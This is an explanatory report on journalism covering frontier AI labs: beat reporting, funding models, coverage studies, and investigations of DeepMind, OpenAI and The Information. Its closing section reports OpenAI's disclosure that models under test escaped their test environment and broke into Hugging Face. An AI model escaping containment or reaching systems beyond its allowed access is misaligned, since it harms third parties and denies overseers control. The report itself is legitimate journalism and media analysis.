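# The newsletters, magazines and AI reporters that broke investigative stories on frontier AI labs

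## The AI beat and how news outlets pay for it

Frontier labs are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. A small group of outlets has done much of the investigative reporting on these labs: The Information, a technology news site funded mainly by subscriptions; Future Perfect, a section of the American news site Vox funded partly by donors; the magazines TIME and Fortune; Platformer, a newsletter run by the journalist Casey Newton; and a few smaller newsletters. It is hard to tell whether their different sources of income affect what they are willing to publish about AI companies, because a story that an editor rejects usually leaves no public trace.

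Outsiders have always found it hard to learn what happens inside the labs. OpenAI and Anthropic grew as private companies, which in the United States do not have to publish their accounts. Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, is listed, but its accounts cover the whole group. The labs keep the workings of their strongest models confidential, along with the data and methods behind them, and they have staff sign secrecy agreements. For years, much of what the public knew about a lab's finances or internal disputes therefore came from the company itself or from people who had agreed not to disclose it.

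That changed in part during 2026. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's lab xAI, sold shares to the public in June. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, with trading due to begin the next day (Anthropic, 2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the offering raised a record $81.3 billion, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion. OpenAI also filed paperwork in June, and Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*, quoted the company's reason for announcing the filing: "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it."

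A listed company has to publish audited accounts and warn investors about risks to the business, and reporters read those warnings. Platformer noted in April 2026, for instance, that SpaceX had told investors in a regulatory filing that inquiries into sexually abusive AI images could hurt its access to foreign markets. But securities law does not generally require a lab to explain how it decided that a model was safe to release, or why a group of researchers resigned, so reporters still have to find that out in other ways.

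### Three routes to a story

A scoop is news that one outlet publishes before any other. Reporters get scoops about AI labs in three ways, which differ in how much they depend on the lab's help.

A supplied exclusive is news that a company chooses to give to one outlet first. A lab might offer the first interview about a new product, or a day inside its offices before a launch. The company picks the outlet and the timing, and has a good deal of influence over what the reporter sees. Supplied news often comes under an embargo, an agreement to receive information early and publish nothing before a set time. Embargoes are useful because a reporter with three days to read a technical paper will probably write a better article than one with twenty minutes, but the company decides which reporters get the extra time.

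Access is anything a company can grant or refuse a reporter, such as interviews, briefings, early use of products, invitations and replies to questions. In a freeze-out, a company refuses to deal with a reporter or outlet after coverage it disliked.

Other stories begin when an employee, former employee, investor or business partner tells a reporter something the company has not announced. Reporters don't need the company's cooperation for these stories, but the work is slow. In the same April 2026 Platformer column, Newton described receiving a promising tip on the messaging app Signal and feeling something nearer to dread than excitement, because verifying it would take calls and in-person meetings, and might require finding new sources. A tip can also be wrong, or come from someone with a grudge. Reporters normally ask the company to respond to the claims before publishing, but they can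 still publish if it declines to comment.

Document-based reporting uses records the outlet has obtained, such as internal messages, contracts, court papers or regulatory filings, so it does not need the company's cooperation. Some records come from inside sources, so this method overlaps with source-based reporting. Documents have a large advantage over recollections, because the company can dispute what a document means but will have trouble denying that it exists. Courts are also a useful source. When Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in April 2026, any reporter in the room could hear the company's leaders questioned under oath, and none needed OpenAI's permission to attend.

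Reporters often combine access to a company with leaked documents. A reporter with a leaked memo still wants someone at the company to explain it, and one who visits the office for a friendly interview may meet the person who sends a memo a year later. Access can therefore help investigative reporting. When a company cuts it off, outlets that rely on interviews and early product trials lose their main material, while those that work from court records and former employees lose only a quote from the company.

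### Five sources of income

Most of the expense of original reporting is reporters' time, including days when they make calls and publish nothing. Outlets pay for it from five sources, usually in combination, and each source makes the outlet depend on different people.

- Subscriptions make an outlet depend on its readers. That sounds like the cleanest arrangement, and perhaps it is, but the readers of a specialist publication may work in the industry it covers. Newton lists executives, policy professionals and communications staff as the people for whom Platformer has long written.
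- Advertising and events make it depend on companies that want to reach those readers. The April 2026 column carried a sponsor's message for an AI product from the software company Atlassian.
- Philanthropy makes it depend on foundations and individual donors, who can decline to renew a grant. The Pulitzer Center (2025), a non-profit that supports journalism, set up an AI Accountability Network because it thought that media caught up in the hype were failing the public.
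- A wealthy owner makes it depend on one person's willingness to go on covering losses, and exposes it to whatever else that person owns.
- A licensing deal, a contract under which an AI company pays a publisher to use its articles, makes it depend on a company that its own reporters may be investigating.

Newsrooms' standard defences against conflicts of interest include firewalls, disclosure and recusal. A firewall is a rule that keeps funders, owners and advertisers out of editorial decisions. It can stop an advertiser from ordering a change to an article, though the editor can still know who the advertisers are. A disclosure is a published statement of a tie that could affect coverage, such as the line at the top of Newton's column stating that his fiancé works at Anthropic. It leaves readers to judge the tie's effect without seeing the article that a reporter without the tie would have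 written. A reporter who recuses goes further and withdraws from the stories that the tie affects.

Different sources of income also encourage different kinds of work. Subscribers pay for what they cannot read elsewhere, which favours scoops, though an exclusive supplied to a reporter serves as well as a leaked document. Advertising tends to favour quantity and speed, and the quickest AI story to produce is a write-up of a company announcement. These are tendencies at most, and an outlet with several sources of income is subject to several of them at once.

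### How AI became a full-time beat

A beat is a subject or company that an editor assigns a reporter to cover continuously. A few outlets had AI beats before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Melissa Heikkilä, for example, was an AI correspondent at Politico Europe before she joined MIT Technology Review in May 2022. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalism Zero* repeats a figure from TIME that ChatGPT had 100 million active users within two months of its release.

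Large newsrooms responded within weeks. The Financial Times named Madhumita Murgia its first artificial intelligence editor on February 8, 2023. *FT creates AI editor role to lead coverage on new tech* (Tobitt, 2023) described the editor as a lead correspondent who would write across the paper, report to the technology desk and help its news editor develop the coverage. *How the FT is leading the way by hiring an AI editor* (Roush, 2023) excerpted Murgia's own account, in which she said the job was to break news and to dig into how the technology works and what it does to business and society. The paper later hired Heikkilä, according to Talking Biz News' *Financial Times hires Heikkilä as AI correspondent*.

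At that stage one reporter could cover all of AI, but by 2025 a single company was becoming a full-time beat. In August of that year The Information made Sri Muppidi its beat reporter on OpenAI and Anthropic. Muppidi had joined to cover venture capital and start-ups, and *Muppidi to cover OpenAI for The Information* (Roush, 2025) recorded that Muppidi had regularly reported on the two labs' financial performance and projections, which private companies do not publish. *The Information's Woo moves to the OpenAI beat* (Roush, 2026) reported that the site made OpenAI Erin Woo's primary beat in June 2026, moving Woo from Google. Talking Biz News, the trade site that carries these notices, also recorded that Cory Weinberg, a senior reporter on share offerings, had switched to Anthropic. Weinberg's experience suited the beat, because Anthropic was about to make the largest share offering on record.

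Other newsrooms also assigned journalists to AI. Business Insider hired Stephen Council in March 2026 to cover companies that make large language models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and hired a second reporter to cover robotics (Roush, 2026, *Business Insider hires two reporters to cover AI, emerging tech*). The Christian Science Monitor created the post of AI bureau chief for Aaron Glantz, and the Washington Post hired Miriam Waldvogel, a new Princeton graduate, to cover technology and AI.

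Hiring announcements seldom give the size of a team, so any count has to rely on the names in them. Between August 2025 and the middle of 2026, The Information, a specialist publication, assigned three reporters to OpenAI or Anthropic. It has also announced a bureau chief for AI and enterprise software, Nathaniel Popper. Adding up such announcements across the industry would overstate the growth in AI reporters, because a hire at one outlet often leaves a vacancy at another. The Wall Street Journal's new AI infrastructure reporter, Anissa Gardizy, came from The Information, and Sharon Goldman left Fortune's AI beat to start a newsletter.

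A reporter who covers a single company learns who sits on which team and who has fallen out with whom, and can tell when an official statement is odd. But a freeze-out by that company does more harm to this reporter than to one who covers the whole technology industry and can write about another company for a month. A reporter whose only subject is OpenAI therefore needs sources that OpenAI's press office does not control.

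### Fewer technology reporters overall

The new AI jobs opened in a shrinking industry. Newton wrote in the April 2026 column that "there is now less tech journalism overall", and blamed half a decade of layoffs and closures, the collapse of traffic on the open web and the troubles of the big media companies. Many technology writers had left newsrooms to start newsletters, so there was more commentary but less original reporting. Newton was explaining a decision to publish on a looser schedule and report more, and so had a reason to stress the shortage. But others had made similar complaints years earlier. The Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) records that J. Scott Brennen, lead author of a 2018 study of British AI coverage from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, was already pointing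 to cuts in science and technology reporting.

Both trends can occur in the same newsroom. Before Business Insider hired its two San Francisco reporters, it had begun to publish AI-generated stories under the byline "Business Insider AI News Desk". TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI* reported that move alongside thousands of job cuts across the industry, and quoted Business Insider's editor-in-chief, Jamie Heller, on using AI for quick stories that would not gain much from more reporting. In principle, a newsroom could automate routine items and use the savings to pay for difficult ones, but it could also automate them without funding any more difficult reporting.

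Companies, meanwhile, have plenty of people to help them supply news. Everything-PR's *6 PR People for Every Journalist* (2026) calculated that the United States has 6.4 public relations professionals for every working journalist, using federal counts of 315,900 public relations specialists and 83,200 managers. The ratio is a public relations trade site's own calculation and covers every industry, so it is weak evidence about AI labs, but it gives a rough idea of how much ready-made material an overworked reporter can draw on.

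### What the coverage looks like

Researchers have tried to measure how far AI coverage follows the companies. The usual starting point is *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 Reuters Institute study by Brennen and Nielsen that covered eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles centred on new industry products, announcements and initiatives, a category that ranged from smartphones to running shoes. One article in eight mentioned Elon Musk. A third of the sources came from industry, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, about twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. (The study's press release described this as a third of articles. A later Reuters Institute summary, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, describes it as a third of unique sources, which fits the study's wording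 better.)

In 2018 there was no ChatGPT, and hardly any newspaper had a reporter who covered only AI. AI coverage has since grown enormously. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) counted 293,729 mainstream articles on generative AI in European online media between January 2022 and July 2025.

Yet the later studies still find companies at the centre of coverage. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined a sample of New York Times articles from the first three months of 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Of everyone mentioned, 3.5% came from civil society organisations. For 2025, *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, by Carma, which sells media monitoring, summarises 12,000 articles from 500 leading outlets in 37 markets. Carma found that OpenAI received 22% of all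 coverage of individual AI companies, against 4% for Anthropic, and that chief executives made up 43% of the leading groups of commentators. Favourable coverage, 57% of the total, rose around model launches, big conferences and investment announcements and fell in between.

The 33%, 67% and 43% figures measure different things, so they can't be read as a trend. The first is a share of sources, the second a share of people quoted in a single newspaper, and the third a share of commentator groups in a commercial study. In all three, company people are the largest single group, both before and after the specialist beats arrived.

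Tone is harder to measure than sourcing, and results depend heavily on what researchers count. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, of which 18.3% were positive and 5.1% negative. The positive share is far below Carma's 57%, though both studies found more positive than negative coverage. In *Covering AI in Danish business*, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) read 498 Danish articles from 2025 by hand and judged 47% positive and 21% negative from the headline and subheading. They studied coverage of AI use in Danish companies rather than of the labs, but they found that trade publications were more positive than national news media. This is relevant to funding because trade titles often sell both subscriptions and advertising to the industry they write about. However, trade titles also write less about employees and regulation,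 so the Danish figures cannot separate the effect of who pays from the effect of the topic.

North American news outlets appear to cover AI more negatively than outlets in China, India and the Middle East, but less negatively than they cover other subjects. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared 8,924 AI articles published by 12 English-language outlets in these four regions between January 2022 and September 2024. Two language models labeled the articles, and human raters checked a sample of the keywords. Piper and Pearman estimated that a North American article about AI had a 33.1% chance of being negative, compared with less than 15% in each of the other regions and 40.8% for North American articles that were not mainly about AI. North American articles about AI were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson than those from the other regions,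 but that gap shrank to 5.0 points when they controlled for whether each article's tone was negative, neutral or positive.

*Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) is the study closest to the mechanism at issue. It covers 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. The three papers were cautious overall and wrote more about present uses than about grand futures. Their tone was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers. One would expect this if supplied news arrives with its favourable framing attached, but also if reporters don't bother to call a critic about a harmless product, and a content analysis can't distinguish between the two explanations. The articles also date from July 2021 to June 2022, just before the labs became daily news.

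None of these studies counts investigations separately, and a few dozen important stories would be too few to stand out in a sample of 12,000. The studies do show that coverage clusters around announcements and then moves on. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, told Straight Arrow News in *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* that coverage lacks follow-up on whether the product worked, whether people adopted it and what it cost them. Those questions take longer to answer, she said, and news organisations under financial pressure struggle to pay for the time.

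## Reporting on OpenAI and DeepMind before ChatGPT

Investigative stories about AI labs were infrequent before ChatGPT, but four stand out. In 2016, New Scientist obtained a contract showing how much hospital data DeepMind was receiving. In 2019, The Economist's magazine 1843 examined who controlled DeepMind after Google bought it. MIT Technology Review published a critical profile of OpenAI in February 2020. In May 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind had tried and failed to win more independence from Google.

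### DeepMind and the Royal Free's patient records

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. By early 2016 DeepMind was working with Britain's National Health Service (NHS) on Streams, an app that warns doctors of acute kidney injury. That April, Hal Hodson reported in New Scientist (*Revealed*, 2016) that the collaboration went far beyond what DeepMind had announced.

Hodson had obtained the data-sharing agreement between DeepMind and the Royal Free NHS Trust, which runs three London hospitals. The agreement gave DeepMind a wide range of health data on the 1.6 million patients who pass through those hospitals each year. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, dates the agreement to September 30, 2015, and describes the records as partial but identifiable. (It also gives 1.6 million as the number of records from five years of treatment, where Hodson gave it as the number of patients in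 one year.)

A Google spokesperson told MedCity News (2016) that DeepMind had made "all this public" on its website two months earlier, and that the agreement revealed nothing additional. The Royal Free said it supplied the data under strict rules and for direct clinical care only. Under the agreement, a third party would store the data in the UK, and DeepMind had to delete its copy when the agreement expired in September 2017. But according to KirCCS, a cyber security research centre at the University of Kent, the trust first claimed that DeepMind would receive no identifiable data, and then had to correct itself.

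Google and Hodson could both have been partly right, since a company can announce an app without making clear how many people's records it will use. The legal question was whether the patients knew. In May 2017 someone leaked a letter from Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who advises on the confidentiality of health records. She wrote that the trust and DeepMind had not followed guidelines, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *NHS and Google DeepMind broke privacy laws with Streams trial* (2017).

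After a year-long investigation, the UK data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ruled on July 3, 2017, that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. One reason was that the trust had not adequately told patients that it would use their data in a test, according to the ICO's announcement in WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017). The law firm HSF Kramer (2017) wrote that the trust had failed to comply with at least four of the Act's data protection principles. The ICO asked the trust to sign an undertaking to change its practices but did not fine it. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017) doubted that the ICO could have done so, because the law allowed fines only for breaches likely to cause substantial damage or distress.

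The ruling supported the core of Hodson's story and made the trust's defence look weak. Hospitals can normally share records with the people treating a patient without asking first, but the ICO described this use as a trial of a new system. The ICO ruled against the hospital trust and did not find that Google had misused the data. Headlines saying DeepMind had broken the law, including Mobile Marketing Magazine's, went further than the ruling.

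### Who controlled DeepMind

Hodson's second investigation, *DeepMind and Google* (2019), relied more on people than on a contract. Hodson asked who was in charge of DeepMind, which wanted to build the world's most powerful AI and had sold itself to Google. The article opens in 2010 with Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind founder, hesitating on a stage near San Francisco before admitting to an interest in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical program that could perform any intellectual task a person can.

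Futurism, a technology news site, highlighted the article's claim that when Google bought DeepMind, Hassabis secured safeguards and ethical review boards that might keep AGI in the hands of his own team. Futurism also noted that some of Hodson's anonymous sources doubted DeepMind would ever build AGI, because its famous successes had little-known weaknesses.

Readers had no good way to check either claim. A regulator had the power to investigate the Royal Free case, in which one party was a public hospital trust, but no regulator had a reason to ask how Google and its subsidiary DeepMind divided authority. Confirmation had to wait for another reporter with inside sources. The doubts about DeepMind's technology have held up less well, since Google DeepMind is now a frontier lab. The sources may have been sincere, but they were forecasting, and a reporter can't verify a forecast by finding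 a second person who agrees with it.

### Three days inside OpenAI

Karen Hao, a reporter at MIT Technology Review, spent three days in OpenAI's office in August 2019. OpenAI was then nearly four years old and still presented itself as a transparent non-profit, although it had just accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. Hao told PBS that she was the first journalist to profile the organisation.

Hao's editor suggested the OpenAI profile. Hao later told the Nerve, a British outlet, that OpenAI had seemed just serious enough to deserve a profile but not serious enough for the magazine's senior AI reporter (Cadwalladr, 2026, *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’*). Hao was early in her career, had trained as a mechanical engineer and had worked briefly at a start-up.

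OpenAI had agreed to the visit and Hao expected a warm welcome, but she found the staff very controlling about what she could see and whom she could talk to. She considered this normal for a company but odd for a non-profit that promised openness. Her first meeting was with Greg Brockman, then chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. She asked why anyone should spend billions of dollars on this particular problem when the money could do good elsewhere. She had meant it as an easy question, but by her account Brockman paused for around 12 seconds. The pause proves very little, but it gave her a reason to keep asking, and she went on to interview nearly three dozen people, including current and former employees.

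The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) quoted the profile's central finding the day after it appeared: "a misalignment between what the company publicly espouses" and what it did in private. Hao wrote that competition and the need for money were eroding OpenAI's founding commitment to openness. OpenAI had published its early research in full, but it now kept some projects quiet and had employees sign non-disclosure agreements. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left OpenAI's board, publicly agreed with the criticism.

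Hao thought she had been "quite nice to them". OpenAI evidently disagreed, and she told Cadwalladr that it blacklisted her from interviewing people there. She later learned that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had emailed the staff about the article. In her paraphrase, Altman wrote that it was bad and would affect fundraising, but that they should do good work and prove the reporter wrong, because a public fight would only draw attention to her. This account is second-hand, and "bad" could mean damaging or accurate, but it suggests that OpenAI blacklisted her as a considered response to the article.

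OpenAI's side of the argument is easier to find in documents it published later, during its dispute with Musk. In a June 2017 email that OpenAI released, Sutskever updated Brockman and Musk and attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. Experiments on that scale need a lot of computing power, which a charity would have struggled to pay for, so on this view OpenAI had to raise private money to do the research at all. OpenAI chose which emails to release, but Sutskever wrote this one before the Microsoft investment and Hao's visit, so it can't have been an excuse invented for her.

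Later evidence supports much of what Hao reported about commercial pressure. According to Tech Brew's summary, a New Yorker investigation from April 2026 drew on memos by Sutskever, who had been present for Hao's first interview, and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former safety lead. These documents describe safety commitments that OpenAI diluted or abandoned as commercial pressure grew. Neither man is a neutral witness, because Amodei now runs Anthropic, a direct competitor, and Sutskever took part in the attempt to remove Altman. But Amodei took his notes while at OpenAI, so they are harder to dismiss than a rival's recollections.

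Hao told Big Think that she used to believe OpenAI had started with good intentions and later gone wrong. She now thinks its founders wanted from the beginning to replace Google as the dominant AI company. However, she has become more generous about one of OpenAI's early decisions. When the company held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019, citing the risk of misuse, many outside experts called it a publicity stunt. Hao eventually concluded that employees who sincerely feared AI had led the decision.

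### Reporting without the company's help

The freeze-out alarmed Hao, who wondered whether she had misunderstood her job. Her mentors told her not to play what they called the access game, and to find other sources if a company stopped cooperating. That meant approaching employees, former employees and people close to the company without going through its press office. She was conducting an interview when news broke of Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023.

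*Empire of AI*, the book that came out of this work in May 2025, draws on interviews with more than 260 people. Its argument is broader than the profile's. *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025), published in The Nation, explains that Hao compares OpenAI to a colonial power and sees its ambitions as going beyond market share.

OpenAI did not cooperate with Hao on her book. In a Mashable interview that CCStartup reposted, she said the company had promised for months to take part but never did. Altman gave her no interview, according to NPR (2025). Shortly before publication, he posted that some books about him were coming out and recommended the two he had taken part in. There were only three, so Hao took this as advice not to read hers. Some months after publication, she told Big Think that OpenAI had not responded to the book.

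Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, one of the books Altman recommended, came out on the same day as Hao's. Hagey had interviewed Altman, his family and his friends. The Economist's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* called Hagey's book the authorised version but "no hagiography", and said OpenAI's distance from Hao made her account sharper. According to *Book Review* in the AI newsletter Transformer, Hao corroborates virtually everything in Hagey's book and often adds to it.

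So despite the refusal, Hao seems to have missed few facts about what happened inside the company. But the two authors used similar sources, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Hao had also spent more than five years on the subject by then, and had far more people to call than a reporter who lost access to OpenAI in the first month of a new beat would.

In November 2025, Hao acknowledged a factual error in *Empire of AI* after Andy Masley and others had checked the text, according to the book's Wikipedia article. The book had greatly overstated how much water a planned Google data centre in Chile would use compared with local residents. The error did not affect the reporting on OpenAI's leaders, but it weakened one of Hao's most striking examples of the industry's effect on poorer places.

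### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

In May 2021, Parmy Olson of The Wall Street Journal returned to the question Hodson had raised in *1843* magazine. Citing people familiar with the matter, Olson reported that DeepMind's senior managers had been negotiating for greater independence and that Google had ended the talks the month before. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) listed some of the options DeepMind had proposed, including a partial spin-out and the kind of legal structure that non-profit groups use. Instead, an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

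The 1843 article made it seem possible in 2019 that the safeguards from the sale would leave Hassabis's team in control of AGI. But the managers spent years asking for a new structure, which suggests those safeguards were not enough. They also had little to bargain with. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* pointed out that Google was covering DeepMind's large losses and wanted to make some money from its research.

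Google's next big decision, to merge DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research team, in April 2023, was consistent with Olson's account. Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that the company wanted to "significantly accelerate" progress and avoid falling behind competitors. Hassabis became head of the combined unit, so he gained influence inside Google even though DeepMind had lost its bid for independence. The merger can't confirm what the two sides said in private talks two years earlier, but it does show that Google kept control of DeepMind.

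### Who paid for these stories

New Scientist, The Economist, The Wall Street Journal and MIT Technology Review, which belongs to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, all sell subscriptions and advertising. Their exact mix of income probably mattered less than the fact that their readers wanted news about many subjects besides AI. Hardly anyone subscribed to MIT Technology Review in 2020 specifically for news about OpenAI, so OpenAI could make Hao's work harder but could not take much business away from her employer.

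Hao thinks publishers are more vulnerable now. She told Cadwalladr that AI companies prey on a failing business model, because many publications rely on scoops for traffic and subscribers. She has a stake in that view because she built her career without the companies' cooperation, but it fits the way subscriptions reward scoops.

The weakness of general publications was that they seldom returned to the subject. Two years passed between Hodson's article on the control of DeepMind and Olson's. A reporter can follow a lab month after month only if their employer sees a market for the results or someone else pays for the time. There was a market for Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which its publisher lists as a New York Times bestseller and the winner of a National Book Critics Circle Award. Hao says that Altman's post recommending the other two books brought hers a lot of attention.

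## The Information: scoops paid for by subscribers

Jessica Lessin left The Wall Street Journal in 2013 to start a technology news site funded only by subscriptions. The Information opened that December at $399 a year. CJR's *Inside (The) Information* (2016) reported that Lessin had paid for the launch with family money, though not "tens of millions of dollars", and had kept full ownership. She was still the sole owner in April 2026, when The Information said on its About page that it had no venture capital or corporate owners.

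### Why the stories have to be exclusive

Before the launch, Lessin asked six people in technology and finance, from entrepreneurs to hedge fund investors, what they wanted to read. She settled on exclusive stories and data-heavy analysis, and left company announcements to other reporters. At first she refused income other than subscriptions because, as she told Simon Owens in *Inside The Information's paywall strategy*, a publisher with a mixed business model "can muddy that very clear editorial objective".

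Because The Information charges a high price, it has to report things its subscribers don't already know. When the site started, a subscription cost $399, close to the price of a full Wall Street Journal subscription, and subscribers got two stories a day. People who pay that much for technology news tend to work in the industry or invest in it, and they have already seen the press releases. Martin Peers, then the managing editor, said in Digiday's *How Jessica Lessin used her reporting chops to build The Information* that he had worked at seven newspapers and had never seen such insistence on exclusive, specific stories.

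Those stories then bring in more subscribers. Lessin told Owens that a big story attracts many readers directly and sign-ups stay high for weeks afterwards. Exclusives also seem to keep existing readers. In Digiday's *The Information's Jessica Lessin on five years of subscription journalism*, she said that more than half of subscribers paid annually and very few cancelled.

The Information also set up a Slack channel where subscribers could talk to its reporters, and Digiday noted that the channel could be a good source of tips. A manager at an AI lab might therefore be a subscriber, a source and the subject of a story.

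Subscription funding suits reporters who cover one company for years. In a New York Times interview excerpted in *Lessin on how The Information’s tech coverage differs* (Roush, 2025), Lessin said that the most important stories come from slowly gathering material about particular companies and people. She worried that other newsrooms were giving talented reporters very broad beats.

### Growth since 2013

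The newsroom grew from eight editorial staff two years after the launch, according to Digiday's *The Information’s Jessica Lessin*, to 23 reporters by 2018. In April 2026 the About page listed 36 people under "Editorial", including Lessin and several people who work on graphics, data and design.

Subscriber numbers are less complete because Lessin has usually declined to give an exact figure. Fortune (2016) put the audience in the single-digit thousands that August. Digiday gave more than 10,000 a few months later, and Substack was still using that figure five years after the launch, so it is little help in measuring growth in between. By 2022 the site had about 45,000 paying subscribers. Smooth Media's *Make media profitable again* pointed out that the 2023 figure of 475,000 active readers includes people who receive only free newsletters.

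The Information was cash-flow positive by the summer of 2016, and Nieman Lab (2021) described it as profitable. In 2018 more than 90% of its revenue came from subscriptions, and Lessin said it employed no salespeople.

The Information has kept growing, but the source of its growth has changed. In September 2026, *The Information's Lessin explains its growth* (Roush, 2026) summarised a podcast in which Lessin gave the latest figures. Growth in 2025 was in the "high 20s" percent. In the first half of 2026, revenue and profit rose by 30%, and the increase came from advertising and sponsorship. Lessin said subscriptions were holding up but were "definitely the harder part of the business".

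The site's prices are consistent with that remark. In November 2026 The Information still charged $399 a year for its basic subscription, which is much less, after inflation, than in 2013. It offered readers aged 30 or under two years at $225 a year. It had also cut the price of Pro, a version with databases and company organisation charts, from $999 to $749. Publishers often discount, so this is only weak evidence that new subscribers have become hard to find.

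### Does it still depend only on its readers?

The About page describes the formula as "100 percent" aligned with readers. In the next paragraph, the company says it sometimes does business deals with companies it covers, such as event sponsorships, and that these never affect coverage. The first claim was close to true when subscriptions brought in over 90% of revenue, but it is now much harder to defend.

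The Information is a private company and doesn't have to publish how its revenue divides, but a rough calculation shows how a business can come to rely much less on subscriptions in a short time without losing subscribers. If subscriptions still made up 90% of revenue in early 2025 and then stayed flat, other income would have had to quadruple for total revenue to rise by 30%, and the subscription share would have fallen to about 69%. The real figures will differ, because sponsorship had been growing for years and subscriptions may have grown a little too.

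On its partnerships page, The Information offers sponsors messages across its articles, app, homepage and emails. Sponsors can also buy full takeovers of some newsletters, sponsor annual editorial projects and hold events jointly with the newsroom. A Google Cloud message appeared on a July 2026 story about OpenAI. Google Cloud belongs to Alphabet, which competes with OpenAI through Google DeepMind.

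The Information also appears to have loosened its rules separating sponsors from journalists. About three years after the launch, Digiday reported that the site did not allow its event sponsors, which had included Goldman Sachs, Comcast and Alibaba, on stage. But in April 2024, The Information published a recap of Lessin's on-stage conversation with a co-founder of Whalar, an agency for online creators, under the label "Partner Content". The same series includes a discussion of corporate AI that Amir Efrati, now one of the site's top editors, led in partnership with a Comcast programme. Neither Whalar nor Comcast is a frontier lab, and readers can see from the label that a commercial arrangement exists. But Efrati also reports on OpenAI, so the same journalist may host a partner's discussion of AI and investigate an AI company.

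The site's daily video show, TITV, also has sponsors. The Information's job advertisement *Producer, Sponsorship and Events* asked for someone who could "thoughtfully integrate sponsors into TITV programming" and balance sponsors' aims against editorial standards. The Information cannot fully separate journalism from sponsorship because Lessin, as both editor-in-chief and chief executive, is responsible for the stories and for the income from companies that might dislike them.

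Around the site's third anniversary, Lessin told Digiday that "all great media businesses eventually have multiple revenue streams." In 2026 she said the growth was "all powered by the journalism", because people come to the site to stay ahead of the news. This is plausible, since sponsors pay to reach investors and executives who would stop reading if the scoops stopped. Advertising therefore gives the site a reason to keep publishing them.

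But sponsors and readers have different interests when a story embarrasses a sponsor. The public evidence is modestly reassuring. In 2026 the site ran exclusives about Google's talks with the Pentagon over a classified AI deal and about an unreleased Google chip, and Google probably didn't want either story published. Two stories are too few, however, to establish whether sponsors influence the site's coverage.

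### What it has reported about AI companies

The Information won an award for its coverage of OpenAI's board crisis in November 2023. Its other AI scoops mostly concern money, unreleased products, personnel, safety and government.

The Information's financial stories often rest on internal forecasts. In late 2025 it reported that OpenAI expected at least 220 million people to pay for ChatGPT by 2030. In early 2026 it reported that Anthropic had raised its revenue forecast for the year by 20% but expected to become cash-flow positive later than it had previously forecast. On April 9, 2026, Sri Muppidi discussed OpenAI's internal projection of $102 billion in advertising revenue by 2030 in an episode of The Information's TITV, *OpenAI’s $102B Advertising Forecast, Nebius’ AI Acquisition Talks, Meta’s New AI Model*.

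Stories about unreleased products show competitors and customers what a company is building. In July 2026, The Information published an exclusive about Google's plan for "Frozen", a chip that would run AI models much more efficiently. That October, its AI Agenda newsletter published *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*, about a video model that OpenAI had dropped earlier in the year when it cut projects that used a lot of computing power.

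Personnel stories can show a change of strategy before a company announces one. In April 2026 The Information reported that leaders of OpenAI's Stargate project were leaving in a shake-up of its data centre plans. In August, Aaron Tilley explained how an Apple iCloud policy had contributed to employee leaks before Apple accused former staff, now at OpenAI, of stealing trade secrets. By then, more than 400 former Apple employees worked at OpenAI. The site's Pro subscription also includes more than 60 company organisation charts.

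The best-known safety story followed an announcement by OpenAI. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Some commentators took the disclosure as a boast about how capable the models were. Two days after the disclosure, The Information reported that the episode had shocked and unsettled the company, according to multiple people at OpenAI.

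Axios and other outlets already knew about the incident from OpenAI, so the new information was how people inside the company had reacted. Their reported alarm is evidence against a publicity stunt, though the anonymous employees may have had their own reasons to describe the reaction that way. It also reflects badly on OpenAI, which had run the test without expecting this result.

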